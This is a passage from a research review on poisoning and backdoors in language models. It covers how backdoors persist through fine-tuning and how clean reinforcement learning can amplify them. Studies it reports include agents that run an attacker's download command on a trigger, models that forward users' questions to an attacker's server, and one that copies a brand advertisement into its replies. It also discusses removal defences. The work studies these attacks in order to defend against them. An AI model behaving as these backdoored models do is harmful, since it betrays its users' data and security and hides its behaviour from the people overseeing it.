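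These results don't establish whether backdoors and memorised text follow the same law. The prompt-repeating poison made up 0.1% of the data, or about 210 million tokens, which is 500 times as much as in Souly and colleagues' experiment with 250 documents. It therefore provides little evidence about the minimum amount of poison needed. The canaries were separate strings, so their scores don't measure how readily the model would write a trigger. Bouger and colleagues mention that Apertus, another open family of models, also has backdoors from pretraining. It could be used for a direct comparison.

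A backdoor seems to need many pairings of trigger and target, which can occur in varied texts, whereas verbatim recall usually needs the same passage repeated many times. Carlini and colleagues inserted a canary 10,000 times into the training data for Smart Compose, but the model memorised it too weakly for them to extract it, although that model was much older.

Counting exact copies can be misleading even for verbatim recall, because a model can sometimes recite a passage with no exact copy in its training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk took 1,000 passages that an existing model could complete word for word, many of them software licences and other boilerplate, removed every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model. It still completed 74.4% of them, presumably because similar passages remained. Poisoned documents that share a long target text could likewise reinforce one another,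 even if no two documents are identical.

Model size may also affect backdoors and leaked benchmark questions differently. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor was about equally strong at every model size, while the effect of leaked benchmark questions grew with size. But the gibberish attack succeeded so completely with 250 documents that a stronger effect in larger models could have gone undetected.

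### Early evidence on safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family on the fixed-reply and insecure-code tasks, then gave them standard safety training. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good replies, was the most effective remedy, especially for smaller models. However, Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors after pretraining.

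*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, studied poisoned pretraining data in models of up to 7 billion parameters. A backdoor that made the models produce gibberish survived both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two replies. Backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not survive. Bordt and Pawelczyk note that the gibberish backdoor persisted even when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned.

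Souly and colleagues found that their own backdoors were easier to remove. They had taught models to switch from English to German after a trigger, and then fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5-turbo, between 50 and 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, the full set of 2,000 examples brought the rate close to zero. However, these examples directly opposed the backdoor's behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what that behaviour is can't choose such examples.

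Clean training without such examples gave mixed results. In Llama, 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples after the poison reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. In Pythia, continued pretraining on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. In one run, clean training made the backdoor harder to set off by accident, because the model soon stopped responding to strings that merely resembled the trigger but still often responded to the trigger itself.

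### From pretraining to a deployed agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through a complete training pipeline. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, with a poison rate of 0.1%, and then used only clean data to train them as agents that write terminal commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agents write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's website and runs it.

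One trigger was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user's own request could supply. The table shows the percentage of prompts with the trigger for which at least one of 32 answers contained the attacker's command, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger | Parameters | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
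|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |

The test uses a chat format that the models had not yet learned after pretraining, so the figures from that stage probably understate how much of the backdoor the models had retained. The rise after supervised fine-tuning is therefore not evidence that clean data strengthened the backdoor. DPO and reinforcement learning then changed the figures little.

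Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is for a single answer. With the file path, 50.9% of the largest model's individual answers contained the command, compared with 1.8% with the rare string. If the successes with the rare string had been spread evenly over the prompts, 32 attempts would have produced the command for 44% of prompts instead of 10.5%, so a small group of prompts must account for most of the successes. Results also varied between training runs. For the file path in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the final figure ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

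The form of the poison mattered even more than whether it survived any one stage. The table covers documents that describe the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. Hu and colleagues also tried fake conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. In the largest model, these led to final rates of only 3.2% for the file path and 0.0% for the rare string. The models that did learn the backdoor from prose applied it in a chat format that never appeared in the poison, and to file paths they had not trained on. They also had to remember the attacker's exact web address, so this backdoor combines a general rule with a memorised string.

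The models almost never produced the command without the trigger. On a standard set of terminal tasks, none of the sampled answers contained it at any stage after pretraining. On the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed, at most 0.06% did, or about 19 of 32,000 answers. These results rule out frequent leaks of the command in ordinary use, but they do not test disclosure. A model that learned the rule from prose might state it if an auditor asked about those file paths, even if it never issued the command.

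The experiment also suggests that the number of documents needed depends on the behavior the poison is meant to produce. With 2,500 documents containing the rare string, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model produced the command for 1.4% of prompts after all the later training. Slightly less poisoned text reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' models. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so the exact figure is unreliable.

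### Clean reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor

Reinforcement learning left Hu and colleagues' backdoor roughly unchanged, and the attacker's command presumably earned the agent no reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor behavior that does earn reward. They used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to forward users' questions to the attacker's server. Before reinforcement learning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time.

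The reinforcement learning used clean questions and an unaltered reward for correct answers. The model generated several answers to each question, and training reinforced those that scored above their average. The attacker's server returned correct answers, so responses that used the server tended to score better than the model's own attempts.

In the version without a trigger, Qwen never contacted the server in the first 144 training steps, but did so almost every time by step 300. Haiku's rate reached about 98%. On questions from other datasets, the final rates were about 20% for Qwen and 13% for Haiku. In a second version, the trigger was a common instruction for multiple-choice questions. Qwen's rate on new questions with this instruction rose from about 1% to 30%, and Qwen never contacted the server when the instruction was absent. Haiku's rate rose to about 73% with the trigger, compared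 with about 7% without it.

Amplifying a backdoor through reinforcement learning requires a live server that the model can reach during training. The initial backdoor must also be strong enough that the model sometimes produces the behaviour, because reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that occurs. When Lai and colleagues started from a Qwen model with a poison rate of 2%, 600 steps of this training did not amplify the backdoor.

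Qwen could also learn something from the server that was not in the original poison. The server added a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer to its answers. Qwen copied the recommendation into its replies, and the reward for correct answers reinforced the copied text too. On 103 new questions about 3D printers, mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68%, and Qwen still favored the brand when it did not contact the server. Haiku refused to copy the advertisement.

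### Clean examples that make the poison work

Clean data can also strengthen poison when a model trains on both together, which is a separate question from whether poison persists through later clean training. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on poisoned examples had little effect until they mixed in similar examples without the trigger.

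In one experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen on 5,000 of these lists, which contain no German words, and the copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that Qwen had written for other users without the instruction, the new model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that used other names or no name. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German.

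The other experiments did not rely on one model learning from another's output. The table shows the percentage of times the trigger produced the target.

| Poisoned examples | Target | Poison alone | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of numbers for Michael | Answers in German | 0 | 72.0 |
| Outdated bird names for Michael | A 19th-century persona | 8.1 | 71.9 |
| Replies that cheat on a task, with a prompt asking for this | Harmful answers to unrelated questions | 6.7 | 15.7 |
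| Digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | Other digits with the patch classified as 7 | 9.8 | 60.5 |

Clarke and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. If every list of numbers comes with the name Michael, the model can't tell whether the trait goes with the lists or the name. Clean lists for other users show that it goes with the name. They express this in a simple regression model, where the strength of the backdoor is

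$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ is 1 if the clean task matches the poisoned one and 0 if it is unrelated. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises the strength to 76% if their task matches the poisoned one, but leaves it at 3% if the task is unrelated.

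The formula captures the main pattern but not every result. It does not predict, for example, that 50,000 poisoned examples were enough to teach a Gemma model the German backdoor without any clean data. A minimum number of poisoned examples is also necessary no matter how much clean data is added, and Qwen still needed about 500 poisoned lists when it had 100,000 clean ones.

Souly and colleagues did not find that clean data strengthened their backdoors. This is likely because a pretraining corpus already contains plenty of text without the trigger, so adding more provides little extra contrast with the poisoned examples.

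The German experiment also shows a limit to what an auditor could learn from memorised examples. An auditor with a perfect copy of a poisoned list would see the name Michael but could not tell from the list that the target was German.

### Training a model to ignore a trigger

A developer who knows the trigger can remove the backdoor with a short period of targeted training. In removal experiments, Bouger and colleagues inserted the trigger into ordinary web text but kept the original continuation, so the model learned to continue the text as if the trigger were not there.

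Planting each of the eight backdoors took only about 512 poisoned texts. Training ran for 50 steps of 1,024 texts each, and 1% of those texts contained the backdoor's trigger. Removal took 20 steps with the same share, or about 205 texts containing the trigger. A control run on clean text without any trigger left the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the removal.

Removing one backdoor could weaken others, even those from a different stage of training. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Gaperon, training the model to ignore either the French or the German trigger from pretraining removed both backdoors. Removing a lowercase backdoor that the researchers had added later also weakened the French and German ones.

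One proposed defence is for developers to plant harmless backdoors and then remove them, in the hope that this also disables an attacker's backdoor whose trigger they do not know. It is uncertain whether this would work, since the fixed-sentence backdoors tested mostly survived the removal of others. All eight triggers were sequences of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that kind. The defence might not work against an attacker who used a topic or an ordinary file path as a trigger.

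### Whether disclosure fades at the same pace

None of these persistence studies measured disclosure as triggered reproduction faded, so it is unknown whether the two fade at the same pace. The closest evidence concerns ordinary training text. When Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted single batches of new text into pretraining, the model predicted that text much better immediately afterwards, but the improvement later disappeared. Hu and colleagues' backdoors lasted through several further stages of training, but the model had learned them from many repetitions of the same rule, so the two results can't be fairly compared.

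Later training on clean data could make a model less likely to write the trigger without weakening its response to the trigger. An auditor would then find it harder to extract a backdoor that still works.

Unlearning could reduce the attack success rate to zero while making the trigger easier to extract. Bouger and colleagues' removal data contains the trigger in about 1% of texts. If the model trains to predict every token, as in ordinary pretraining, it gets better at writing the trigger while it learns not to produce the target.
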